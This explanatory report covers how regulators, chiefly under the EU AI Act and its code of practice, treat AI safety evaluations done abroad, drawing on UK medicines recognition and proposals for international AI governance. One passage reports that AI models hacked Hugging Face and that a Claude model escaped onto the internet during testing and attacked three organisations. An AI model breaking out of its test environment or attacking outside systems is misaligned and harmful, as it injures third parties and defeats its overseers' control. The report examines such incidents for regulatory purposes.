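# Recognition of foreign AI safety evaluations and its effect on where AI is developed

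## How one country's AI safety rules reach developers in another

A regulator recognizes a foreign AI safety evaluation when it accepts a safety test conducted in another country as meeting its own requirement. Recognition is needed because companies build an AI model in one country and offer it in many. For example, a company might train a language model in one country, test it there for two months, and then offer it to customers in three others, each with a law requiring proof of safety. One regulator might accept the company's test report. Another might accept it on condition that the company adds tests in the local language. The third might set the report aside and order new tests with its own testers and tasks.

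The home jurisdiction is the country where the testing took place, usually the developer's own. A host jurisdiction is a country where the company offers the model and whose regulator must decide how much to rely on the test report. Repeating the tests for one host takes some time and money, but repeating them for twenty could affect which countries get the model and when, and perhaps where the company chooses to test.

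### What a safety evaluation consists of, and who makes it

A safety evaluation is a structured test that helps someone judge whether a model is safe to develop further or to release. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. Others examine how it behaves when it works alone, including whether it keeps to its task and uses only the computers it has permission to use. In adversarial testing, testers attack the model's safeguards, using trick questions and disguised requests to try to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse.

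The testers pick a version of the model, write or borrow a set of tasks, decide which tools and how many attempts the model gets, score the results, and compare the score with a level they consider worrying. All of these choices affect the outcome. A model that fails a hacking task on one attempt with no tools may pass it on the tenth attempt with a web browser. A score is therefore of little use to a foreign regulator without the test conditions.

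The host country's law also determines what the tests must look for. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A test of hacking skill should give similar results in any country, but the results of a test for threats to fundamental rights depend far more on local law and language.

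AI models are evaluated by their developers, independent external evaluators and AI safety institutes. The developer tests its own model first. It has full access to the model and knows best how it works, but it also has a product to sell. An independent external evaluator is a person or organization that is neither part of the developer nor controlled by it. An AI safety institute, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models and develops test methods.

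Regulators have reason to care who produced an evaluation because so much of the present system relies on what developers say about themselves. Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, criticised EU law for this in an open letter, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. They argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about such things as evaluation results. The groups campaign for strict enforcement, so this criticism is to be expected, but it applies more strongly to foreign developers, whose laboratories and staff are outside the regulator's territory.

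### The EU AI Act as an example

An extraterritorial rule binds companies based outside the territory of the state that made it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, contains an example. Article 2 of the Act covers, among others, "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI model or system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU.

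The EU AI Act applies when a model is first made available in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The Commission, the EU's executive, interprets "making available" broadly. Its examples, cited in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, include a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a web page, a mobile app, and an API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. A developer with no office, server or employee in Europe can therefore come under the Act by opening its chatbot to European users.

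The duty to evaluate is narrower: under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, it applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model lacks such capabilities. The Commission decides, and can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is as capable or has as much impact. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union, whom the authorities can contact, before it places the model on the market.

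Once Article 55 applies, the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. An American company that sells its model in Europe may therefore have to meet EU security requirements at a data centre in Texas.

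Article 55 does not specify where the tests must take place or who must run them. The provider may show compliance through a code of practice or by other means the Commission finds adequate. An evaluation done abroad could therefore count, although the article provides no procedure for recognising one.

The evaluation duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish anyone for neglecting it until 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers now held by its AI Office, which supervises these models. The office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The office says it prefers to start with talks with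 the companies and keeps these powers for cases where talks are not enough. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU can evaluate a model built in California without sending an official to the developer's laboratory. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses faces a fine. The Commission's strongest leverage is probably access to the European market, since a developer that wants customers there has to comply with its demands.

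The AI Office first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent out formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered model security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in these dealings, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Such requests are only a preliminary step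 and may not lead to a formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) points out. They do show that the Act reaches foreign developers in practice, and that the AI Office already wants to know what outside testers have done.

### Market-based and location-based rules

Article 55 is a market-based rule, so it applies when someone offers or uses a model in a territory, wherever the developer built the model. A location-based rule instead applies when a company trains, tests or otherwise develops a model in the territory, whether or not it sells anything there.

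The AI Act also has something close to a location-based rule. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An American company testing an unreleased diagnostic system on patients in a Lyon hospital therefore could not rely on the exemption. The Act would not apply to the same trial in Boston if neither the system nor its output reached the EU.

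A purer case of a location-based rule would be a permit required for every training run above a certain size within a country's borders. A developer could avoid the permit by training elsewhere, but moving its laboratory would not remove a duty that depends on sales. Foreign evaluations also come up more often under a market-based rule, because many countries may ask for proof about the same model and each must decide how to treat an evaluation done abroad. Under a location-based rule, the testers are usually in the regulator's own territory.

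### What a market-based rule leaves out

A market-based rule does not cover a model before it goes on sale, or a model that is never sold. Training and laboratory testing abroad fall under the exemption in Article 2(8). Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The hard case is a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write software or to help design its next model.

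The European Commission has closed part of this gap with guidelines on how it interprets the EU AI Act. In its view, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model in-house for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

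Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to AI that companies use internally. Apollo, which tests models as an external evaluator, calls this an open question but leans towards thinking the Act applies. The main textual objection is that Article 2 covers "putting into service", the phrase that best fits in-house use, only for AI systems, and mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Apollo replies that companies nearly always build a model into a larger system before their staff use it, and that under the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) a model built into a system counts as placed on the market. Apollo also reads the research exemption narrowly, so that work aimed at a product would not qualify.

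Even Apollo's reading requires some link with Europe. The four routes it describes involve use in the EU, use on the EU market, staff or a developer based in the EU, or output used there. A model that an American company runs in the United States for American staff, with results that stay in the country, appears to fall outside the EU's rules. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The home jurisdiction may therefore be the only one that requires an assessment of a model used only in this way, in which case a European regulator has no requirement that a foreign evaluation could meet.

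In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gone onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at all, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

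The text gives some support to both positions. The companies can point to the exemption for testing before release, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* similarly said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether the model in question was already on offer in Europe at the time, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. In December 2026 the same sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

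### Recognition, harmonisation and deregulation

People easily confuse recognition with harmonisation and deregulation, which can also spare a developer repeated tests. Harmonisation makes two jurisdictions' rules the same, while deregulation removes them. Recognition leaves both sets of rules in place and concerns only whether work done under one can satisfy the other.

Suppose a host country requires developers to test whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, using a supervised trial with volunteers. The developer's home country tests for the same risk with a list of questions written by biologists. If the two governments agree on a single method, they have harmonised their rules. If the host keeps its requirement but finds that the biologists' questions give it as much assurance as its own trial, it has recognised the foreign evaluation. If the host drops the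 requirement, it has deregulated.

Two countries can harmonise their tests without recognising each other's results. If each requires its own laboratory to run the same test, the developer still has to go through it twice. Common methods do make recognition easier, because a regulator can readily understand a foreign score. Article 55 provides for a common method within the EU. Once a European "harmonised standard" exists, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

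The AI Act also contains a provision that resembles recognition, but only between EU laws. Under Article 2(13), which an amendment added, the Commission may limit certain duties for high-risk AI in products where other EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. The provision does not cover tests done under American or Japanese law.

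The nearest European example of deregulation is a postponement. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The duties have not been repealed, but until those dates developers of these systems need not give the EU any proof under these provisions, so the question of whether it would accept foreign proof does not arise. The duties in Article 55 have not been postponed.

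Recognition can become deregulation in practice. A host country that accepts every foreign report without reading it still has a formal safety requirement but has stopped applying it to foreign developers. To avoid that, the regulator has to compare each foreign evaluation with its own requirement and be able to reject the evaluation.

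## Accept, accept on conditions, or reject: how a regulator can choose

Before accepting a foreign safety evaluation, with or without conditions, a regulator has to know whether it would be accepting a single test result, the work of a particular evaluator, a foreign authority's verdict on a model, or a foreign country's whole set of rules.

### What a regulator can recognise

Suppose a laboratory in the developer's home country reports that a new model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. If a regulator in another country recognises this result, it accepts the figure without repeating the test but decides for itself whether 12 is too many. It has to trust that the laboratory ran the test as described, on the version of the model that the developer will sell, and that the tasks resemble real hacking.

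A host that recognises the evaluator accepts the laboratory's reports in general, including reports on models that do not exist yet. It therefore has to trust that the laboratory is competent and independent of the developers, and will remain so. That usually calls for accreditation, in which a recognised body inspects the laboratory and can later remove it from the accredited list. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on how the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute could work together, suggests that the two develop consistent ways to accredit the organisations that design evaluations.

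If the home authority concludes that the model is safe enough to release, the host can adopt that verdict. The host then relies on foreign officials' judgment of how much risk is tolerable, as well as on their measurements. A model that solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks may be tolerable in a country with well-defended hospitals and banks but too dangerous in one without them. Sometimes there is no verdict to adopt. The UK institute does not apply rules or investigate breaches, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, so other countries can use only its results.

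A host that recognises the home country's whole rulebook treats every developer that complies with it as complying with the host's own law. The host has to trust that the foreign law covers the same models and hazards, that the foreign authorities enforce it, and that they will not weaken it later.

At present the differences between countries are probably too great for this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules for general-purpose AI in a group including the EU, South Korea and Singapore cover the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of the twenty define what falls under the rules. Fifteen of these use a written description or name the kind of content produced, and only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. A very large model could therefore face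 strict duties in one country and fall outside the definition in another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, also finds disagreement over key definitions and scope. Recognising a single test result largely avoids this problem, because the number of hacking tasks a model solved does not depend on how a law defines the model.

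### The case for each answer

Medicines regulators have long faced the same choice when another country has already approved a product. *Harmonizing health*, a study of medicines regulation worldwide, defines three levels of review. In a verification review, the regulator relies on the earlier approval and only confirms that the product meets set criteria. In an abridged review, it uses the data from trusted authorities' assessments and concentrates on local requirements. In a full review, it examines the complete file itself. For AI evaluations, these would correspond roughly to acceptance, conditional acceptance and rejection.

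The main argument for accepting foreign evaluations is that it saves time and scarce experts. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines*, a study of medicines regulators in southern Africa, observes that no regulator can do everything itself as workloads grow and products become more complex. AI regulators are short of testers too. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, by March 2025 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the EU's AI Office had not carried out a technical evaluation. An expert who would otherwise spend two months repeating a competent foreign test can instead study a hazard that nobody has examined.

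Britain comes close to outright acceptance for medical devices. According to Chambers' *Life Sciences 2026* (2026), a legal guide, Great Britain accepts the EU's CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU rules, until 30 June 2030 at the latest, depending on the type of device. The regulator is consulting on whether to keep accepting the mark indefinitely.

A regulator that accepts a foreign evaluation also accepts any mistakes in it. If twenty countries accept one laboratory's report, a hazard that the laboratory overlooked reaches all twenty. The laboratory may also have reasons to be lenient, for instance if the developer is a large employer in its country. Supporters of acceptance can reply that twenty repeated tests would share many of the same mistakes, and that testers would do more good by looking for other hazards. This is a good reply only if regulators spend the time they save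 on other tests, which a government that accepts foreign reports to cut its budget probably will not do.

A regulator that rejects foreign evaluations keeps control of the decision and the evidence behind it. The host country does not depend on another country's politics, and a second team examines the model. Thurnherr and colleagues give reasons for separate work even between two friendly governments. Tests of national security threats involve secrets that are harder to protect when more people know them, and the UK might want a different risk threshold from the EU for dangers that are mainly local. They also suggest that both sides interpret the results independently where the methods are still uncertain.

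A country with a small market, however, may not be able to insist on rejection. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that the UK lacks both the United States' influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. If a country in that position demands its own two-month test, it might receive the model late or not at all. It could test only for hazards that depend on local conditions or could be catastrophic, but it would then be accepting the rest of the foreign evaluation, which is conditional acceptance.

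A host that accepts on conditions might require extra tests in the local language, access to the original test records, or a right to retest. Each condition may be sensible, but together they can cost as much as a full evaluation. The host can limit this cost by publishing the conditions in advance and applying the demanding ones only to riskier cases, so that simple cases pass quickly.

### When a second test is worth its cost

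A regulator can weigh these arguments with a short calculation. It should retest if

p × m × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious hazard, m is the chance that the foreign test missed the hazard if there was one, and d is the chance that a retest would find a hazard the foreign test had missed. H is the harm, in money, that the host would prevent by finding the hazard, and C is the cost of the retest, including the delay. The product pmd is the chance that the retest finds a hazard the foreign test missed, and pmdH is the expected benefit of the retest.

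In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of a serious hazard (p = 0.02), the foreign test misses 30% of such hazards (m = 0.3), a missed hazard would cause $5 billion in harm (H), and a retest costs $8 million (C). The chance that the model has a serious hazard that the foreign test missed is then 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. If a retest would find 40% of missed hazards (d = 0.4), its expected benefit is $12 million, which exceeds its cost, so the regulator should retest. If it would find only 10% (d = 0.1), the expected benefit falls to $3 million and the regulator should accept the foreign result. The break-even point is a d of about 0.27.

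Regulators can easily overestimate d. The foreign test in the example catches 70% of serious hazards. If a second test of the same quality made errors independent of the first's, it would catch 70% of the hazards the first one missed, and the benefit would be $21 million. In practice, similar tests tend to miss the same hazards. If the foreign testers overlooked a model's hacking skill because they gave the model no web browser, a second team with the same set-up will probably overlook it too, so d is close to zero. A team that adds a browser is much more likely to find the skill.

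Repeating a test is less useful when the host and the foreign laboratory use the same methods, so a host that would run the same test should usually accept the laboratory's result. If it is worried about what the laboratory missed, it should pay for a different kind of test.

The calculation also shows when a condition is worth imposing. Repeating the whole evaluation for $8 million is not worthwhile if it finds only a tenth of the missed hazards. But if a small extra test, such as asking dangerous biology questions in the local language, finds the same tenth for $1 million, the host should require it, because the expected benefit is $3 million.

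The result depends on whose losses the host counts. If half of the $5 billion in harm would fall on other countries, a retest at d = 0.4 is worth only $6 million to a host that considers only its own losses. That is less than the $8 million cost, so the host accepts the foreign result, even though the retest would have been worthwhile for the world as a whole. Hosts can also retest too much. If twenty hosts each order a retest, the first few will find most of what can be found, but the others will still pay $8 million each. One retest with costs and results shared among the hosts would avoid both problems.

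Nobody knows p or m precisely, because the models are new and serious accidents are rare. If p is 0.002 instead of 0.02, the benefit at d = 0.4 drops from $12 million to $1.2 million, and if p is 0.2 it rises to $120 million. A regulator can partly avoid this uncertainty by calculating how high p must be for the retest to be worth its cost, which is roughly 1.3% with the other numbers unchanged. Officials may find it easier to judge whether p is above that level than to name a figure. They should also add to C the cost of false alarms, since a retest can wrongly hold back a safe model.

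The calculation is less reliable when the harm is irreversible. It treats a 0.24% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $12 million. That is reasonable for a wave of online fraud that the authorities could stop within a week. It is much less reasonable for an engineered pathogen, where no later decision can undo the harm and any money value for H is close to a guess. By contrast, a developer can still release a delayed model next month. For irreversible hazards, a regulator could reasonably require a second test by a different method even when the calculation favours acceptance.

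### How the UK recognises foreign medicines approvals

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines in the UK, has run a system of conditional acceptance since 1 January 2024. The finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, had promised a simpler system in 2023, with "rapid, often near automatic sign-off" for products already authorised in selected countries, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff.

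MHRA keeps more control under the system that followed, the *International Recognition Procedure*. A company can apply with an approval of the same product from Australia, Canada, the EU or the wider European Economic Area, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. MHRA then makes a "targeted assessment" and can reject the application if it finds the evidence too weak.

Route A is for simple cases and takes 60 days. The foreign approval must be less than two years old, and the manufacturing process must be the one the foreign regulator approved. Route B takes 110 days, and the foreign approval can normally be up to ten years old. An application goes to Route B if it meets any of more than twenty criteria. These include a medicine that is the first of its kind, a foreign approval that was itself conditional, newer clinical data than the foreign regulator saw, and a foreign assessment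 that relied on guidelines MHRA has not adopted. If major objections remain at the end of Route B, the application moves to the ordinary national timetable of 210 days.

The foreign regulator must have carried out a full review itself, so a company cannot use an approval that was based on recognition. Otherwise, approvals in several countries could all rest on one review. The supplementary information to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* adds that the company must submit the complete foreign assessment in English, with only personal data blacked out. The company must also disclose whether another listed regulator has refused the product, so it cannot present only the most favourable opinion. If the foreign licence later lapses, the UK licence does not lapse automatically, but the company must report the reason.

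These terms come from the guidance as it stood in September 2025. The change log of MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2026) records revisions in January and July 2026, which updated submission deadlines, added sections on scope and validation, and clarified how the timetable can be extended. The 60-day and 110-day targets still applied in September 2026, the month covered by the latest figures from MHRA (2026):

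| Route | Target | Median in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Route A | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recognition, Route B | 110 days | 109 days |
| National, new active substance | 210 days | 86 days |
| National, established medicine | 210 days | 200 days |

MHRA decided all recognition applications on time that month, and 96% since April. Yet its own full review of new active substances was faster than Route B. The comparison is rough because the routes handle different medicines and one month may include few applications. The medians for both recognition routes are also so close to the deadline that they may reflect how MHRA schedules its work. IPI (2025), a pharmaceutical trade journal, reported lower averages for May 2025, at 53 days for Route A and 99 for Route B. Even so, a host cannot assume that conditional acceptance will be quicker than its own evaluation.

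Companies may wait longer than the official figures suggest. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, used data from a freedom-of-information request and found that 456 applications had received decisions by 1 May 2025. The average review time was 184 days for the 14 new active substances it examined on Route B. One possible reason is that MHRA can stop the clock for up to 60 days while a company answers questions, and longer if the company asks for an extension. Eleven of the 14 applications relied on the EU's regulator, and those medicines became available in the EU before the UK. The three that relied on American or Canadian approvals reached the UK first, but three cases are too few to show a pattern.

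The official in charge of the procedure said in Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that companies relying on an EU approval could expect a decision within 60 days, while others might wait longer. The EU's requirements are similar to the UK's. Pharmacy Business reports that, according to a trade body for makers of generic drugs, 85% of applications based on EU approval finish in under three months. This fits the calculation above. When two regulators look for the same things in the same way, the second is left with little to find, so its review can be short.

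Even among medicines regulators, accepting a foreign decision is unusual. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* distinguishes such recognition from "reliance", in which a regulator gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but reaches its own decision. Among larger regulators, it names only Mexico, the UK and New Zealand as using recognition in the strict sense. The UK procedure has elements of both because it includes a targeted assessment and a right to reject.

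An AI regulator could borrow the idea of a short route and a long route. The short route would be for models that a listed foreign institute tested recently and that the developer has not changed since. A model with a new kind of capability, or with tools added after the test, would take the long route. The requirement that the product be the same would probably be the hardest part to copy. A medicine has a fixed list of ingredients, but a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards several times a year, so the regulator would have to decide which changes make the foreign test out of date.

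### Proposals for AI

The proposal most like the UK medicines procedure came from a meeting of experts at Oxford on the frontier AI law that the UK government was then preparing. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the UK rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, so it would apply to some foreign developers but not all. The experts concede that no country can create a system of mutual assurances alone. As of July 2025, the government had not yet passed the law it had promised (Ritchie and colleagues, 2025).

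An emergency power makes acceptance safer because the host can correct a mistake after the model's release. In the calculation, it lowers H, but only for harm that develops slowly enough for officials to notice and stop it, and only if the host has kept enough experts to recognise the danger. The power is weakest for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers, because a regulator cannot recall the copies. Caputo and colleagues suggest that the UK offer developers of such models free evaluations and safety certification, to draw them into the system. Testing these models is probably the best use of a host's own testers, since the test is only useful before release.

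While Caputo and colleagues write about a national law, Thurnherr and colleagues consider how closely the EU and UK bodies should work together on each of their tasks. They distinguish four levels. In collaboration, staff from both bodies solve a problem together. In coordination, each body adapts its work to the other's to avoid duplication. In communication, the bodies share information without expecting each other to change anything. In separation, each works alone.

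The brief assigns parts of the same evaluation to different levels. The two bodies could run joint tests of models already on the market, agree on who evaluates which systems, and share testing tools. Each would work alone on tests that need sensitive information or special access to the model. The brief places mutual recognition of results under collaboration, which it recommends where little secrecy is involved and especially where good evidence already exists to guide the work. It therefore supports recognizing the results of well-understood tests and getting a second opinion on uncertain ones. This agrees with the calculation, since an uncertain method has a higher m.

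Dividing the tests between the two bodies does not settle who decides when they disagree about a result. The brief proposes regular meetings on interpretation, which would help. But if the two disagreed about a model on sale in Europe, only the AI Office could act on its view.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies or models. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's oversight of AI meets a common minimum standard. National regulators would still deal with the developers, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to open them to foreign inspectors. The proposal is based on existing international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering.

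Countries would enforce the standard through trade. A participating country would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to it. The organisation could make such bans a condition of certification. Under this system, countries would have to act together to spare a country that breaks the rules, whereas normally they have to act together to punish it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting only chips, so that a country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import the most advanced ones.

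This kind of certificate covers a country's general supervision, and a good regulator can still miss a hazard in a particular model, so hosts would still need a way to question individual evaluations. The threat of exclusion works only if the certified countries form a large enough market. If the countries with the leading developers stayed out, an import ban would cut the participants off from the most advanced models. Trager and colleagues accept that the system may have to start with a small group. They also warn that states might try to use the organisation for political ends or to obtain developers' technology.

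A treaty could remove much of the need for recognition by making oversight international from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would require audits of the models, information security and the developers' management, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. Each country would then receive the results of audits it had helped to supervise. This would also avoid twenty separate retests, but governments would have to agree on the threshold and the audit standards.

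The World Health Organization already certifies medicines regulators without using trade bans. It assesses national authorities and lists those that perform at an advanced level. *From benchmarking to global leadership* describes how Singapore's regulator joined the list. Nine authorities, including those of Australia, Egypt, Switzerland and the UK, now treat Singapore's regulator as a reference, and Australia uses its decisions and reports to shorten its own reviews. The listing does not oblige any of the nine to rely on Singapore's regulator. A similar list of AI authorities would need much less agreement between governments than an import ban, and a host could use it to decide which foreign evaluations need only a light check.

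## What current AI laws say about evaluations made abroad

The EU's AI Act expressly allows some foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems, but only if the EU has an agreement with the foreign country. EU rules for the most advanced general-purpose models include standards for outside evaluators but no requirement about where they are based. Australia is preparing a law that might accept evaluations by foreign AI safety institutes. California lets its officials accept compliance with federal rules in place of one state duty, but has no similar arrangement for foreign rules.

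### Foreign assessment of high-risk systems in the EU

High-risk AI systems are those whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or guides a medical device. Before selling one in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements. For some systems, the assessment must involve a "notified body", an organisation, often a private testing company, that an EU member state has designated to check products. For many others, including recruitment software, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider assess its own product.

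The European Commission's *Article 39*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, allows a body from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body on two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with the country under whose law the body is established. The body must also either meet the requirements of Article 31, such as competence and independence from the companies it assesses, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Such a body "may be authorised", so meeting the conditions does not seem to give it a right to do the work. The article does not specify who decides whether a foreign body's compliance is equivalent, so the agreement would presumably have to settle that.

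Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act supports recognising the results of competent bodies wherever they are established, provided that the bodies meet the Act's requirements and that the EU has concluded an agreement "to that extent". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties itself. This one refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which is meant to stop product rules and tests from obstructing trade more than necessary. The phrase "to that extent" suggests that the agreement must cover assessments under the AI Act, so a treaty under which the EU accepts another country's tests of electrical equipment would probably not be enough. The recital also encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements, under which two jurisdictions accept each other's assessments.

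Article 39 of the AI Act allows a foreign laboratory to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU, but the laboratory must test products against the Act rather than its own country's safety rules. If the EU had such an agreement with the home country of a company that makes face-recognition software, a laboratory there could assess the software for the European market, and the company would not need a notified body in Germany or France. Any tests the laboratory had already done under its own country's law would help only where the two laws require the same thing. Where they differ, the laboratory would have to run two sets of tests, though the company could still deal with a single laboratory that knows its product and speaks its language.

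There is still time to negotiate agreements before many companies need them, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### Why Article 39 does not help developers of general-purpose models

Article 39 is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. A foreign body under Article 39 does the work of a notified body, but notified bodies have no role in the evaluations that Article 55 requires. Even under an agreement with the United States, an American laboratory could not use Article 39 to certify that a language model complied with Article 55, because the Act provides for no such certificate.

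Both sets of rules can apply to the same technology. For example, a company might use another company's language model to build a system that decides which hospital patients need urgent care. If the system needed assessment by a notified body, a foreign body authorised under Article 39 could do it. The language model's developer would still have to meet Article 55 if the model posed systemic risk.

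### Foreign evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The most detailed rules on outside evaluators for general-purpose models are in a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how a provider can meet the duties of Article 55. If a provider does not sign the code, the AI Office has to judge any foreign evaluation case by case.

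Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, a company that has signed must normally test its model internally and also have independent external evaluators test it. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company cannot control its conclusions. It must also be adequately qualified, meaning it knows the hazard well, has experience testing models and keeps information secure. If it needs access to trade secrets, it must agree to protect them.

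None of these conditions concerns location. A British firm could test a Californian company's model in San Francisco, and the company could use the results to meet its commitment under the code. The requirements for the testers' expertise do not depend on location either. A team can show its expertise through a PhD from any country or similar research experience, a published test method that others use, or three years' work in a relevant field.

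Requiring evaluators to be based in the EU would also have reduced outside testing. Under Appendix 3.5, a company may go without an external evaluator if it fails to find a qualified one despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. If only EU-based evaluators could qualify, more companies could truthfully report that they had found none.

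Before releasing a model in the EU, a company must complete a full risk assessment, but under the code it need not repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". An American developer that tested a model for its home market in March could therefore use the same results for a European release in June. This is probably the closest the EU's rules for general-purpose models come to accepting a foreign test result, although the provision applies equally to earlier tests done in Europe.

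The earlier tests must still meet the code's standards. For example, testers must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. The tests must also match how people are expected to use the model, so the March results would probably not be enough if the European version came with new tools.

Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find the tests in a report from San Francisco too weak and use its powers under Article 92 to order its own evaluation.

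### What a foreign government's approval counts for in the EU

The code does not say whether a foreign AI safety institute can serve as an independent external evaluator. It defines such an evaluator as a "natural or legal person", and an institute may be only a unit within a ministry, with no legal personality of its own. That seems a weak ground for objecting to an institute's report, because the definition is meant to keep evaluators free of the developer's control, and the code says its terms should be interpreted in light of its purpose.

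A foreign government's conclusion that a model is safe has no formal effect under the code, but it can influence what a company does. Each company that signs must write a safety framework that explains how it manages risk, including whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to develop or release a model. A company could state in its framework that it will delay any release that the UK's AI Security Institute objects to. Even if the institute did not object, the company would still have to complete every assessment the code requires.

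Foreign approval also does not help a company qualify for one of the code's main exemptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The reference model must either have been on the EU market before the code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A newer model sold only in the United States could not serve as the reference, even if the American government had tested it thoroughly.

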